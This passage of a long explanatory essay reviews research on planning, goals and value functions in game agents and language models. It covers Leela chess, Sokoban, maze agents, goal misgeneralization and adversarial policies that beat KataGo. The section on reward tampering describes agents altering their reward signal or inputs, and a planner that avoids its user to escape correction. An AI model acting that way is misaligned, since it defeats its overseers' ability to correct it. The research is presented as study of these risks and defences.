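In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied a network that contains a working look-ahead mechanism and found thousands of positions where its moves don't follow from that mechanism.

The policy head normally takes the output of the last layer as its input. Sandmann and colleagues used the logit lens, which leaves out everything the later layers would add and applies the policy head to the intermediate result. This gives a preferred move for every layer. In many puzzles, which the researchers call forgotten puzzles, the winning move ranked first at some middle layer but not at the end. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if the network, given the first winning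 move, assigned each of the player's remaining winning moves a probability above 50%.

The network still seemed to look ahead in these positions. The follow-up move's square was unusually important, as before, and a probe could read the follow-up move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The researchers also examined the cases where patching showed look-ahead and the winning move still ranked first one layer before the end. In 29.9% of them, cutting the single attention connection that carries the follow-up move backward made the winning move lose first place. In those cases at least, the network probably hadn't found the right move by luck.

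About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network replaced the discarded move with a quiet one, which neither captures nor gives check. Nearly half of the forgotten lines ended in checkmate. Sandmann and colleagues scored each layer's preferred moves using hand-written measures from an older chess engine, such as the safety of the player's own king. Early and middle layers tended to favour attack, while late layers tended to favour safety.

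To test whether this caution was the cause, they used steering, changing the network's behaviour by editing its activations as it runs. They used ordinary games to find the direction in the activations that made the network give more weight to reducing the opponent's threats. They then pushed the activations at the second-to-last layer in the opposite direction. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, its score rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 new solutions and 129 new failures. Pushing in random directions had much less effect.

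This is good evidence that caution matters, but the steering was strong, at about half the typical size of the activations. With steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Steering can't have recovered a discarded answer in those cases, so part of the effect may be that puzzles tend to reward bolder play. The researchers found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks but ran the causal tests on only one, and they don't know exactly how the network implements its caution.

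Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found something similar in a newer Leela network using a different method, which breaks activations down into thousands of simpler features. In the position they studied most closely, White can give checkmate immediately by taking a pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. They traced the checkmate's lower probability to features that put too much weight on one white pawn's defensive duty. This evidence comes from a single position, but it is consistent with the earlier finding.

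### Three answers from one network

One possible explanation is that Leela's training rewarded caution. Leela's policy head, like AlphaZero's, learns to match the visit counts of a search, and that search may avoid sacrifices. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the training search on the forgotten puzzles. They also used the value head to compare the positions after the winning move and after the network's move.

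| On the forgotten puzzles | How often it favours the winning move |
|---|---|
| Training target (the search's most visited move) | 99.4% |
| Value head | 97.0% |
| Policy head | Never, since that is how the researchers selected them |

The researchers suggest that the policy learned a rule that works well in ordinary games, where giving away a queen is usually a mistake, and applied it in positions where it fails. The policy's caution came from neither the training objective nor the value estimate. These positions probably never came up in training, but if they had, the training target would have put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the winning move.

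The comparison slightly favors the value head. It evaluated positions after the move had been made, which amounts to one step of search, while the policy head received only the position before the move. Still, the middle layers ranked the winning move first using only that earlier position.

The previous section described how editing one of MuZero's heads could leave the outputs of the others based on the old goal. In Leela, the heads' outputs conflict even though no one has edited them. The value head rates checkmate above a quiet move, but someone who used that rating to predict the policy head's move would be wrong. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in language-model agents.

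With enough search simulations, the full engine plays the winning move in forgotten puzzles, even though the network's last layer discards it. The engine would need fewer simulations if it took its first guesses from the second-to-last layer. But the last layer also contributes much of the network's strength, so removing it would make the network weaker overall. In a tournament between the layers, the full network was rated 2268 and the second-to-last layer 1670.

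### Sokoban plans that researchers can read and edit

Leela's training used search, so it isn't too surprising that the network learned some look-ahead. The Sokoban agents were trained without search. In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. The agents use DRC, a 2019 network design with a memory laid out like the board, which the network updates several times before each move. Nobody gave it the rules, a search procedure or a separate model for predicting what happens next, but agents of this kind have done better at Sokoban than MuZero.

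In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues trained simple probes on the agent's activations at each square. One probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square, and another predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it. Both did far better than probes given only the board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows formed routes from boxes to targets. Over successive updates, the routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent changed some routes when they ran into problems. The arrows became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move.

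To test whether the agent was following these routes, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long route to the same result. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and a pattern pointing down the long route at its start. Depending on the layer they edited, the agent walked the long route in 90% to 99% of levels and pushed a box along the long route in 56% to 81%. With patterns from untrained probes, the averages were 28% to 34% for walking and 4% to 32% for pushing.

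Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, probed and edited a network's plans on difficult standard levels. Their probe could predict box movements 50 steps ahead with at least 90% accuracy. Editing a box's planned direction changed the agent's move accordingly 49.3% of the time, or 82.5% if the researchers tried every alternative direction and counted success with any of them. The edit tended to fail when the new push would have got a box stuck. When the researchers stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

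The agent behaved like the driver on arriving at the library. The edit changed its plan, but whatever makes a solved level better than a stuck one was still there to produce a new plan. The researchers also suggest a more mundane explanation for some of the failed edits. They changed only one square at a time, so the rest of the old plan was still in memory and may have conflicted with the edit.

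The researchers also looked for something closer to a goal and mostly didn't find it. A probe trained to predict which target the agent would fill next was moderately accurate, but editing the activations it read changed the agent's behaviour only 4.6% of the time. A probe for the value of each plan didn't work. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not choose between plans by comparing their values.

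Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), an overlapping team, later revised that picture in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They found that they could read the plan without probes. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers in the shape of the board, and 59 of them hold the plan directly. In a "push right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means that a box there will go right. When the researchers erased what these 59 channels had carried over from the previous step, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the plan channels lowered it by 41.3%.

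They could then read the planning method from the network's weights.

1. The network marks a few squares next to each box and each target.
2. Other weights extend these marks one square at a time, in a straight line where possible and round a corner where not.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it.
4. If two routes compete for the same box, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other.

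The numbers therefore work partly as a plan and partly as a value estimate. But the value estimate in these channels doesn't score long routes lower than short ones, even though the agent lost 0.1 points for every step in training. The agent still usually takes the short route, because that route is the first to connect a box to a target and can then suppress the longer one. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. An observer would find no dislike of long routes in the channels, because the preference comes from how fast the routes grow. Cummins's chess program brought its queen out early for a similar reason.

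Taufeeque and colleagues argue that this network is a real example of the learned optimizers that Hubinger and colleagues had described. The network builds plans and uses learned numbers to choose between them, but it is less clear whether it explicitly represents an objective. The mechanism that leads boxes to targets is spread across the weights that place the marks and the weights that extend them. The researchers could change the agent's route. By strengthening the weights that extend routes, they also got it to solve a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 levels. Neither edit shows whether an engineer could change the same planner's goal so that it keeps boxes off the targets.

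### The cheese channels

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, came closer to changing where an agent was trying to go. Their agent was trained in mazes with a piece of cheese always near the top-right corner, so when the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes for the cheese and sometimes for the corner.

In about 5,000 mazes where the agent had to pick one or the other, the researchers used three distances to predict its choice correctly 82.4% of the time. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers allowed for the length of the actual path.

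A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers, for a total of 32,768 activations. The researchers looked at images of these channels and found eleven that are active where the cheese is. They then replaced the activations in those eleven channels with activations from other mazes. The agent's most likely move at the point of choice changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. So the channels mainly carry the cheese's location to the rest of the network, though the 11% suggests that they also carry a little other information.

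The researchers then set a single activation in one of these channels to a high value. The agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They had tuned the size of the edit on one maze, and the edit also worked in others, so it passes a modest version of the transfer test. But it didn't work everywhere, and it was less effective for places far from the route to the top-right corner. The average probability, per step, of heading straight for the chosen square was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either, so the network must have other ways of tracking it that the researchers hadn't found.

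Mini and colleagues describe these channels as representing a goal, but "target location" seems more accurate. The edit works like moving the cheese, so its counterpart in the rat experiments is moving the food, not making it unpleasant. After the edit, the agent still treats cheese as it did before. When the researchers copied in a cheese position near the top-right corner, the agent went there, but it ignored one far from the corner, much as it does with real cheese. The choice between cheese and corner therefore seems to be made outside these channels.

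Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. They subtracted the network's activations for a maze without cheese from its activations for the same maze with cheese, and called the difference a "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector from the activations made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, often as if it could not see any. If the vector represented how strongly the agent was attracted to cheese, adding it should have made the agent more likely to go for the cheese, but it had no effect. By contrast, adding a vector for the top-right corner drew the agent towards the corner, while subtracting it had little effect.

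### What value functions encode

Plans and target locations help an agent achieve its goals. A value function, which predicts future reward, seems like a better place to look for the goals themselves. But its predictions also have to reflect how the world works, and it can be difficult to separate that from the agent's goals.

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed two networks that had learned to simulate the Atari games Breakout and Pong. Probes could read the position of the ball and, in Breakout, the score. Shifting the activations in the direction a probe had found changed what one of the simulators predicted next. The Breakout simulator tracks the score but has no preference for a higher one, so a network can have knowledge of the world without preferences about it.

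Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, studied an agent in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent earns 1 point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as mining a diamond, and gains or loses 0.1 for each change in its health. The researchers edited one detail of a situation at a time and recorded how the value function's prediction changed. A diamond is useless without an iron pickaxe, and in 95.6% of cases the prediction was highest when the agent had both, rather than just one or neither. The prediction was higher for a ripe plant than for an unripe one, which the agent can't usefully eat, 99.3% of the time.

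The value function also used the agent's inventory as a measure of progress. Each achievement gives a reward only once, so an agent carrying many tools has usually earned most of the available reward already. When Naderi and colleagues swapped the inventories of early and late situations, both situations had a lower predicted value with the late inventory in 89.1% of pairs. Inventory is a good clue in normal play. But if the agent started with a full set of tools, most of the reward would still be available, and the value function would probably predict that little was left. Someone who read these predictions as the agent's preferences might conclude that it dislikes having tools.

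The same agent ended 69.0% of its episodes by walking into lava. The reward encouraged this, because death by lava carried no penalty, while each loss of health from hunger or thirst reduced the reward by 0.1 points. Just before the agent entered the lava, it was nearly always low on food, water or energy, and the predicted value was negative in about 72% of cases. When the researchers added a 2-point penalty for dying, the behaviour stopped and the agent got better at the two hardest achievements. The value function helped to reveal the flaw in the training objective, but it didn't steer the agent into the lava. In this kind of agent, the value function only guides training, and a separate policy chooses the moves.

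Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, worked out when it is possible to extract the knowledge of the world from the values. They use Q-values, which predict the total future reward for taking an action *a* in a state *s*. For an agent trained on several goals, the Q-value for goal *g* should satisfy

*Q*(*s*, *a*, *g*) = Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × [ *r*(*s*′, *g*) + γ*V*(*s*′, *g*) ]

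where the sum runs over possible next states *s*′, *P* is the probability of reaching each one, *r* is the reward there, *V* is the value from there on and γ is the discount. Ordinary training takes the world, and so *P*, as given and finds the Q-values that fit. Letcher and colleagues take the Q-values, policy and rewards as given and find the *P* that fits. They call this P-learning.

One goal may not provide enough information to recover an accurate model from an agent. If a maze has a single prize, two squares at the same distance from it have the same value, so the researchers can't tell from the Q-values which of them an action leads to. A second prize elsewhere can break the tie. The researchers prove that in a finite world without chance, a single goal is enough if its rewards leave no such ties, while a world with chance generally needs as many goals as states. In practice they often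 needed fewer. Four goals were enough to recover an accurate model from an agent controlling a simulated robot arm. The agent had trained only on reaching positions, but the researchers got nearly optimal behaviour on new goals, such as reaching a certain speed of rotation, by planning inside the recovered model.

This partly qualifies the earlier point that nobody can simply convert MuZero's value head to a new goal, since a value function trained on several rewards can contain enough information to plan for a goal it wasn't trained on. But the recovered model doesn't necessarily reveal the agent's own goal. In Mountain Car, Letcher and colleagues trained one agent on goals about position and another on goals about speed, and recovered nearly identical models from the two. They also had to supply the rewards. Someone who knew neither the rewards nor how the world works could explain the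 same Q-values with many combinations of goal and world.

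## Why do game agents go wrong when the reward is correct?

The Crafter agent walked into lava because its reward penalized dying too little, and the researchers stopped it by changing the reward. Other game agents fail even though their designers rewarded the right thing. An agent may learn to pursue something that coincided with the reward during training. It may play for the right outcome but misjudge how close that outcome is. In principle, it could also interfere with the reward signal. These errors arise in different parts of the agent, so fixing one may not fix another.

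### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. One used CoinRun, a game where the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by touching a coin, which is worth 10. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers placed the coin randomly, the agent usually ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level.

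A later replication in *CoinRun* suggests that the coin had little effect on the agent's behavior. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that an agent with the same kind of training got the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin was placed at random. A crude program that only ran and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, so the trained agent probably picked up most of its coins by accident.

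Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in mazes. An agent that had always found cheese in the top-right corner still went there when the cheese was elsewhere. The agent with the cheese-tracking channels had similar training. Another agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although its training had not favoured colour over shape.

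In a third game, the agent collected keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned points. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It sometimes got stuck trying to reach the pictures of keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

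To count as goal misgeneralization, a failure has to be competent. Langosco and colleagues made this precise by comparing two explanations of a path τ that an agent takes:

*p*(τ, agent) = Σ *p*(τ | *R*) × η(*R*), summed over possible goals *R*

*p*(τ, device) = Σ *p*(τ | *d*) × η(*d*), summed over possible fixed rules of behaviour *d*

Here η is the probability given to each goal or rule before anyone sees the path. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and its paths are, on average, more probable if it is pursuing a goal than if it is following a rule. In a small grid world, the researchers moved the goal and considered a policy that walked straight to the goal's old location. The calculation gave a 99.99% probability that this policy was pursuing a goal. For a policy that had memorised one route and got lost from a new starting point, the probability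 was about 7%.

This definition takes the behavioural view of goals, so it can identify the wrong goal without showing where it is in the network. It is hard to use outside toy problems because someone has to list the possible goals and the sums quickly become too large to compute.

### How many random coins are enough?

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of CoinRun training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin in the test levels. Randomizing its position in more of the training levels helped further.

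That 2% does not hold in every environment. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built three grid worlds modelled on these experiments and varied the share of training levels that separated the intended goal from its stand-in. In two of them, ordinary training kept producing the wrong goal until that share reached about 10%, while in the third, 1% was enough to prevent this.

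Training on a few levels where the cheese is away from the corner may not be enough to teach an agent to seek the cheese. Suppose the best possible score on each level is 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels. An agent that always goes to the corner still scores at least 0.99 on average. If training stops once the agent's average score is within 0.01 of the best possible, it can produce this agent.

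Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tried choosing training levels by regret, the gap between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score. The corner-seeking agent has no regret when the cheese is in the corner and high regret when it is elsewhere, so a program that looks for high regret should keep choosing levels with the cheese elsewhere. The researchers proved that an agent whose worst-case regret is within a small margin of the lowest achievable can't misgeneralize badly on any mixture of the available levels. In practice, regret-based training usually did better than ordinary training but still failed in some cases, especially when the informative levels were very rare. In the keys-and-chests world, one version did worse than ordinary training because it estimated regret badly. The method also needs the reward to be correct on the unusual levels, and it can't select a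 kind of level it never finds or creates.

Predicting which stand-in an agent will learn is harder. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach objects such as a red cross, then gave them pairs of objects to choose between. The choices were fairly consistent, as scores fitted to some pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the other pairs, even though training had never rewarded any such ranking. But shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues saw with the yellow gem. Agents retrained on a second object also remained attracted to features of the first, so retraining with a new reward may leave part of an old goal in place.

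### The policy and the value function learned different things

Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with PPO, a common method in which the value function (the critic) helps train the policy (the actor), so one might expect both to learn the same stand-in for the coin.

The researchers tested the critic on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. Its predictions were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then changed the end wall so that the agent could pass through it. The critic's prediction peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, so an agent that followed the critic would have stayed there or come back. But the agent kept going through the wall all 114 times it reached it.

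The actor had learned something like "move right", while the critic had learned something like "be at the wall". The two could differ because the training levels had nothing beyond the wall. Every step to the right brought the agent closer to the place the critic rated highest, so training never penalised the actor for learning a simpler rule.

These agents don't search, and the critic has no effect on their moves once training ends. If a search used this critic to compare future positions, the agent would have a reason to stop at the wall, since the predicted value falls on the other side. With few simulations, a policy prior that strongly favours moving right might still take it through the wall. Even if the search made the agent follow the critic's predictions, the agent would stop at a wall where there is no coin.

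A search that also used the game's real scoring could do better, at least near a coin. Suppose each step of delay reduces a reward by 1%, and the search looks ten steps ahead. A 10-point coin three steps away is worth 10 × 0.99³, or about 9.7. If the critic wrongly predicts 10 points at a wall 50 steps away, the wall is valued at 10 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 6.1, so the agent takes the coin. If the coin is instead 30 steps away in the other direction, the search doesn't reach it, and the agent heads for the wall.

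MuZero would have to use its reward head instead of the real scoring, and the reward head might have learned the same mistake. In the original levels, "10 points for the coin" and "10 points for reaching the end" fit the data equally well, so a reward head trained only on those levels could have learned either one, and searching longer wouldn't show which was right. Armstrong and colleagues used a proprietary algorithm that looks for several reward functions consistent with the training data. Using unlabelled images from the new levels, it found both. After a person picked the coin version and the agent trained on it, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

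### Why KataGo loses to a weak player

KataGo is an open-source Go program that follows AlphaZero's method and is much stronger than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained to beat it. This adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

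The adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then captures the whole ring. The adversary won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo already plays well beyond human strength. With 10 million simulations, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Amateurs beat the adversary at ordinary Go. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

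KataGo's error is in its value head. In a typical loss, its estimated chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of the game, then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. In Leela's forgotten puzzles, the error was in the policy head, which gave the winning move too low a probability even though the value head evaluated it correctly.

KataGo is still playing to win when it loses to the adversary, but it misjudges who is winning. Extra search made its judgement of the decisive positions more accurate and reduced the adversary's win rate. If KataGo had been aiming to build rings instead, more search should have helped it build them, and it should have lost more often.

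The CoinRun critic also makes a false prediction, because there are no points at the wall. But KataGo's search can correct its mistake because it applies the real rules of Go. If the search follows the right line far enough, it reaches a position where the ring is gone and the value head can evaluate the loss correctly. The CoinRun agent has nothing comparable that favours the coin over the wall. In a MuZero-style program, a wrong goal is harder to distinguish from a wrong forecast, because the search can check learned predictions only against other learned predictions.

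Even 10 million simulations don't correct the value head's error, because most of them end in unfinished positions, which the search evaluates with the same value head. Nearly all the estimates therefore share the error. A low prior may also keep the search from trying the moves that would reveal the danger.

### Three attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after more training it used a slightly different ring and won 47% of games against a defended version with 4,096 simulations.

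In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each. The defender used 65,536 simulations per move in all three cases below.

| Defence | Games won by the new adversary |
|---|---|
| Training from hand-written ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against successive adversaries | 42% |
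| Replacing the network with a vision transformer | 78% |

KataGo's usual network is convolutional, so it builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local method of judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large rings. The vision transformer was a test of this explanation because it can relate distant parts of the board directly, but it had the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that practises only against itself may never meet an opponent that exploits its blind spots.

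With the defences in place, the new adversaries won less often than the original one had against an undefended KataGo. Against the version from the nine-round defence, one new adversary won 81% of games at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096. However, each defence mostly protected the network against attacks it had already seen. The rings that beat the defended versions differed from the earlier ones in size and in the stones inside them, which a human player would hardly notice. Another adversary won 91% of games at 512 simulations by exploiting a completely different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.

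Changing KataGo's reward wouldn't fix these errors, because +1 for a win is already correct. The value head needs to learn what these positions are worth, and so far it has learned that only case by case.

### When the reward signal itself can change

A reward head learns to predict a number, whatever produced it. In most games the only way to raise that number is to play well. But some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and that code could set the score directly. An agent that had experienced this could learn to predict an enormous reward for those moves, and a search using that prediction would choose them.

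*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning theory puts the reward mechanism outside the agent's environment. But for a robot or a program with access to other computers, that mechanism is part of the world, and the agent might be able to reach it.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed when an agent would have a reason to interfere. They compared two ways for a planner to score a plan π that runs from time *t* to time *m*:

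Predicted signal: *V*(π) = expected sum of *R*ᵢ

Current reward function: *V*(π) = expected sum of *R*(*S*ᵢ; θₜ)

The first planner predicts the rewards *R*ᵢ it will receive. The second predicts the situations *S*ᵢ it will be in and scores them with the reward function's current settings, θₜ.

The running example is a grid world where the agent pushes objects into a goal area. At each step it earns 1 point for every diamond in the area and loses 1 for every rock, but it can step on a tile that changes the rock setting from −1 to +1. If the agent has ten steps, an honest plan gets a diamond into the area for the last six and earns 6 points. A tampering plan changes the rock setting first, then gets a diamond and a rock into the area for the last four steps.

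| | Honest plan | Tampering plan |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted signal | 6 × 1 = 6 | 4 × (1 + 1) = 8 |
| Current reward function | 6 × 1 = 6 | 4 × (1 − 1) = 0 |

Both planners predict the future perfectly and start with a correct reward function. Only the first tampers, because its rule for comparing plans is faulty.

AlphaZero is closer to the second planner, because it scores finished games with fixed rules. MuZero is closer to the first, but until it has experienced tampering, its reward head has learned only the original signal, so it may score imagined tampering much as the current reward function would. The danger comes when the agent tampers by chance and the reward head trains on the altered reward.

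### What the argument leaves open

The second planner has a reason to protect its present reward function, even from its owner, if it expects its later choices to follow whatever function is then in force. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which the function wrongly rewards rocks, and a user will correct it if the agent walks past. A planner that anticipates the correction avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues suggest a planner that instead plans as if the present function would govern all its later actions. This planner neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles.

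That conclusion holds only if the reward function affects the world solely through the agent's actions and scores situations but not its own future settings. If people can read the function and respond to it, for instance, the agent could gain by changing what they see.

Scoring plans with the current reward function doesn't stop an agent from tampering with the function's inputs either. If the function counts diamonds in a camera image, the agent can tape pictures of diamonds to the lens, and the unchanged function will return a high reward. Everitt and colleagues suggest applying the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the world instead of to the image. Someone would then have to design a reward function that interprets those beliefs correctly. This could be especially hard in MuZero, whose training doesn't require the hidden state to describe the world.

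Tampering by a trained agent isn't necessarily evidence of the incentive that Everitt and colleagues describe. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained PPO agents to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The agents also earned reward for satisfying simulated needs, and some had a button that reset those needs directly. Agents learned the task in 2 of 80 training runs with the button and 71 of 80 without it. The button could never earn them more than 0.75 points in an episode, and they could earn more by completing the task in all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked. A good planner would have pressed the button once or twice and still reached the goal, but these agents kept acting almost at random. When Metoyer deducted 0.1 points per press, agents learned the task in every run.

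Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested the idea of judging by current values more directly. Their agent first learns a reward model and a value function from experience that contains no tampering. Later, whenever a reward differs enough from the model's prediction, the agent does the following:

1. It copies itself and trains one copy with the new experience and one without.
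2. It scores both copies' behaviour with its current reward model and value function.
3. It discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score.

In four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, this agent did about as well as one trained on the intended reward, while ordinary agents exploited the faulty reward. A simpler version, which froze the reward model and skipped the comparison, did equally well in five of the seven tasks but failed badly where the frozen model contained errors.

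These results support the argument under favourable conditions. In one grid world, the method gave no protection without the initial tampering-free experience. In a task where a bucket made every tomato plant look watered, it worked only when the researchers supplied a model that tracked the real plants. This is again the problem of tampered inputs. In all but one task, the agent scored its copies using the true dynamics of the environment. The underlying agents also chose actions without a tree search. A MuZero-style planner would have to use its own learned model to judge the effects of tampering, and that model is least accurate for actions the planner has rarely taken.

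## Where does a language model get a goal before any reward is used?

A game agent learns from a reward, though it may learn the wrong thing from it. Pretraining, usually the longest part of a language model's training, uses no reward and only teaches the model to predict text. Yet the finished model will often pursue a goal that someone types into its prompt. This is partly because people with goals wrote most of the text, and it is hard to predict what they wrote without modelling what they wanted.

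### What next-token prediction scores

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model returns a probability for every possible next token. Pretraining adjusts the weights to reduce this loss, added up over every position *i* in a document:

*L* = −Σ log *P*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *x*ᵢ is the token that actually came next. A token that the model gave a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the loss, and one that it gave 1% adds 4.6. To produce new text, a program draws one token from the predicted probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

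A training document might be a letter asking a bank for a loan. The loss is low if the model predicts the writer's words, whether or not the bank agreed. The model's predictions can't affect the rest of the letter, because it is already written. In AlphaZero's training, by contrast, each move changes the positions that follow, and the loss depends on the result of the game.

Pretraining doesn't reward a model for changing the world, even in ways that would make text easier to predict. Astral Codex Ten's *janus simulators* gives the example of predicting what an old manuscript says. A person might phone the librarian at Oxford and ask, but GPT, OpenAI's language model, just predicts the text, even if it could explain how to make the call.

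### Predicting people who want something

After a bank refuses a loan, the applicant's next letter might plead, argue or threaten to move the account elsewhere. A model that has inferred what the applicant wants can predict that letter better than one that has learned only grammar and banking terms. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that language models therefore sometimes infer partial representations of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations influence the text the models produce.

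Andreas demonstrated the idea with a toy encyclopedia. Some of its authors believed one set of statements, some believed another, and some believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Each article had one author but did not state the author's type. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles. A probe could read the author's type from the network's activations partway through an article with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average internal state for one type of author, it wrote statements consistent with that type 89% of the time.

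Without further direction, the network produced articles of all three types in roughly equal numbers, so neither set of statements was a belief of the network as a whole. It had learned what each kind of author would write, and something had to determine which one it would imitate.

A language model can learn to represent a writer's intentions from text alone. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which researchers trained a language model on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. One unit in the network distinguished positive from negative reviews with 92% accuracy. Fixing that unit at a high or low value controlled whether the model wrote praise or complaints.

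### Predicting a chess player

In chess, a network trained to predict players' moves can be compared with one trained to win, because both can be given the same positions. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a small language model on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The model received each game as a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learned to predict the next character. It was not given the rules, but 99.8% of its moves were legal, and a probe identified the contents of each square from its activations with 99.6% accuracy.

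The model also estimated how good the players were. A probe could distinguish weaker players (Elo ratings below 1550) from stronger ones (above 2050) with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network. This estimate helps predict moves because strong and weak players choose different moves in the same position.

Karvonen then averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games between strong players and subtracted the average for 2,000 games between weak ones. Adding or subtracting this "skill vector" changed how often the model beat the chess engine Stockfish at its weakest setting.

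| Start of the game | No edit | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

More than 98% of the model's moves were still legal after the edits, so the edits didn't simply break it. Karvonen calculated the vector from turns 25 to 35 of ordinary games, but it worked throughout the game and from scrambled positions.

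Karvonen suggests that the model may have scored low after random moves because it treated the random opening as a sign of weak players and predicted weak moves to match. AlphaZero would search for a win from the same position, however that position arose. But weak players also try to win, so the vector seems to change the skill of the player the model imitates rather than that player's goal.

A model can also play better than anyone it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained one model on games by players rated no higher than 1000 and another on games by players rated no higher than 1300. Both models reached about 1500, but only when the researchers lowered the temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely to be sampled.

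For example, suppose three players each find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise make one particular mistake, different for each player. A model that imitates all three gives the best move a probability of 40% and each mistake 20%. If it samples from those probabilities, it plays no better than they do. At a temperature close to zero, it always picks the most likely move, which is the best one.

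Zhang and colleagues describe this as a majority vote among the players. That still differs from playing to win, because the vote would also select a mistake that most players share. The effect also depends on players making different mistakes. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them, which the researchers attribute to its less diverse data.

### Playing weakly with strong knowledge

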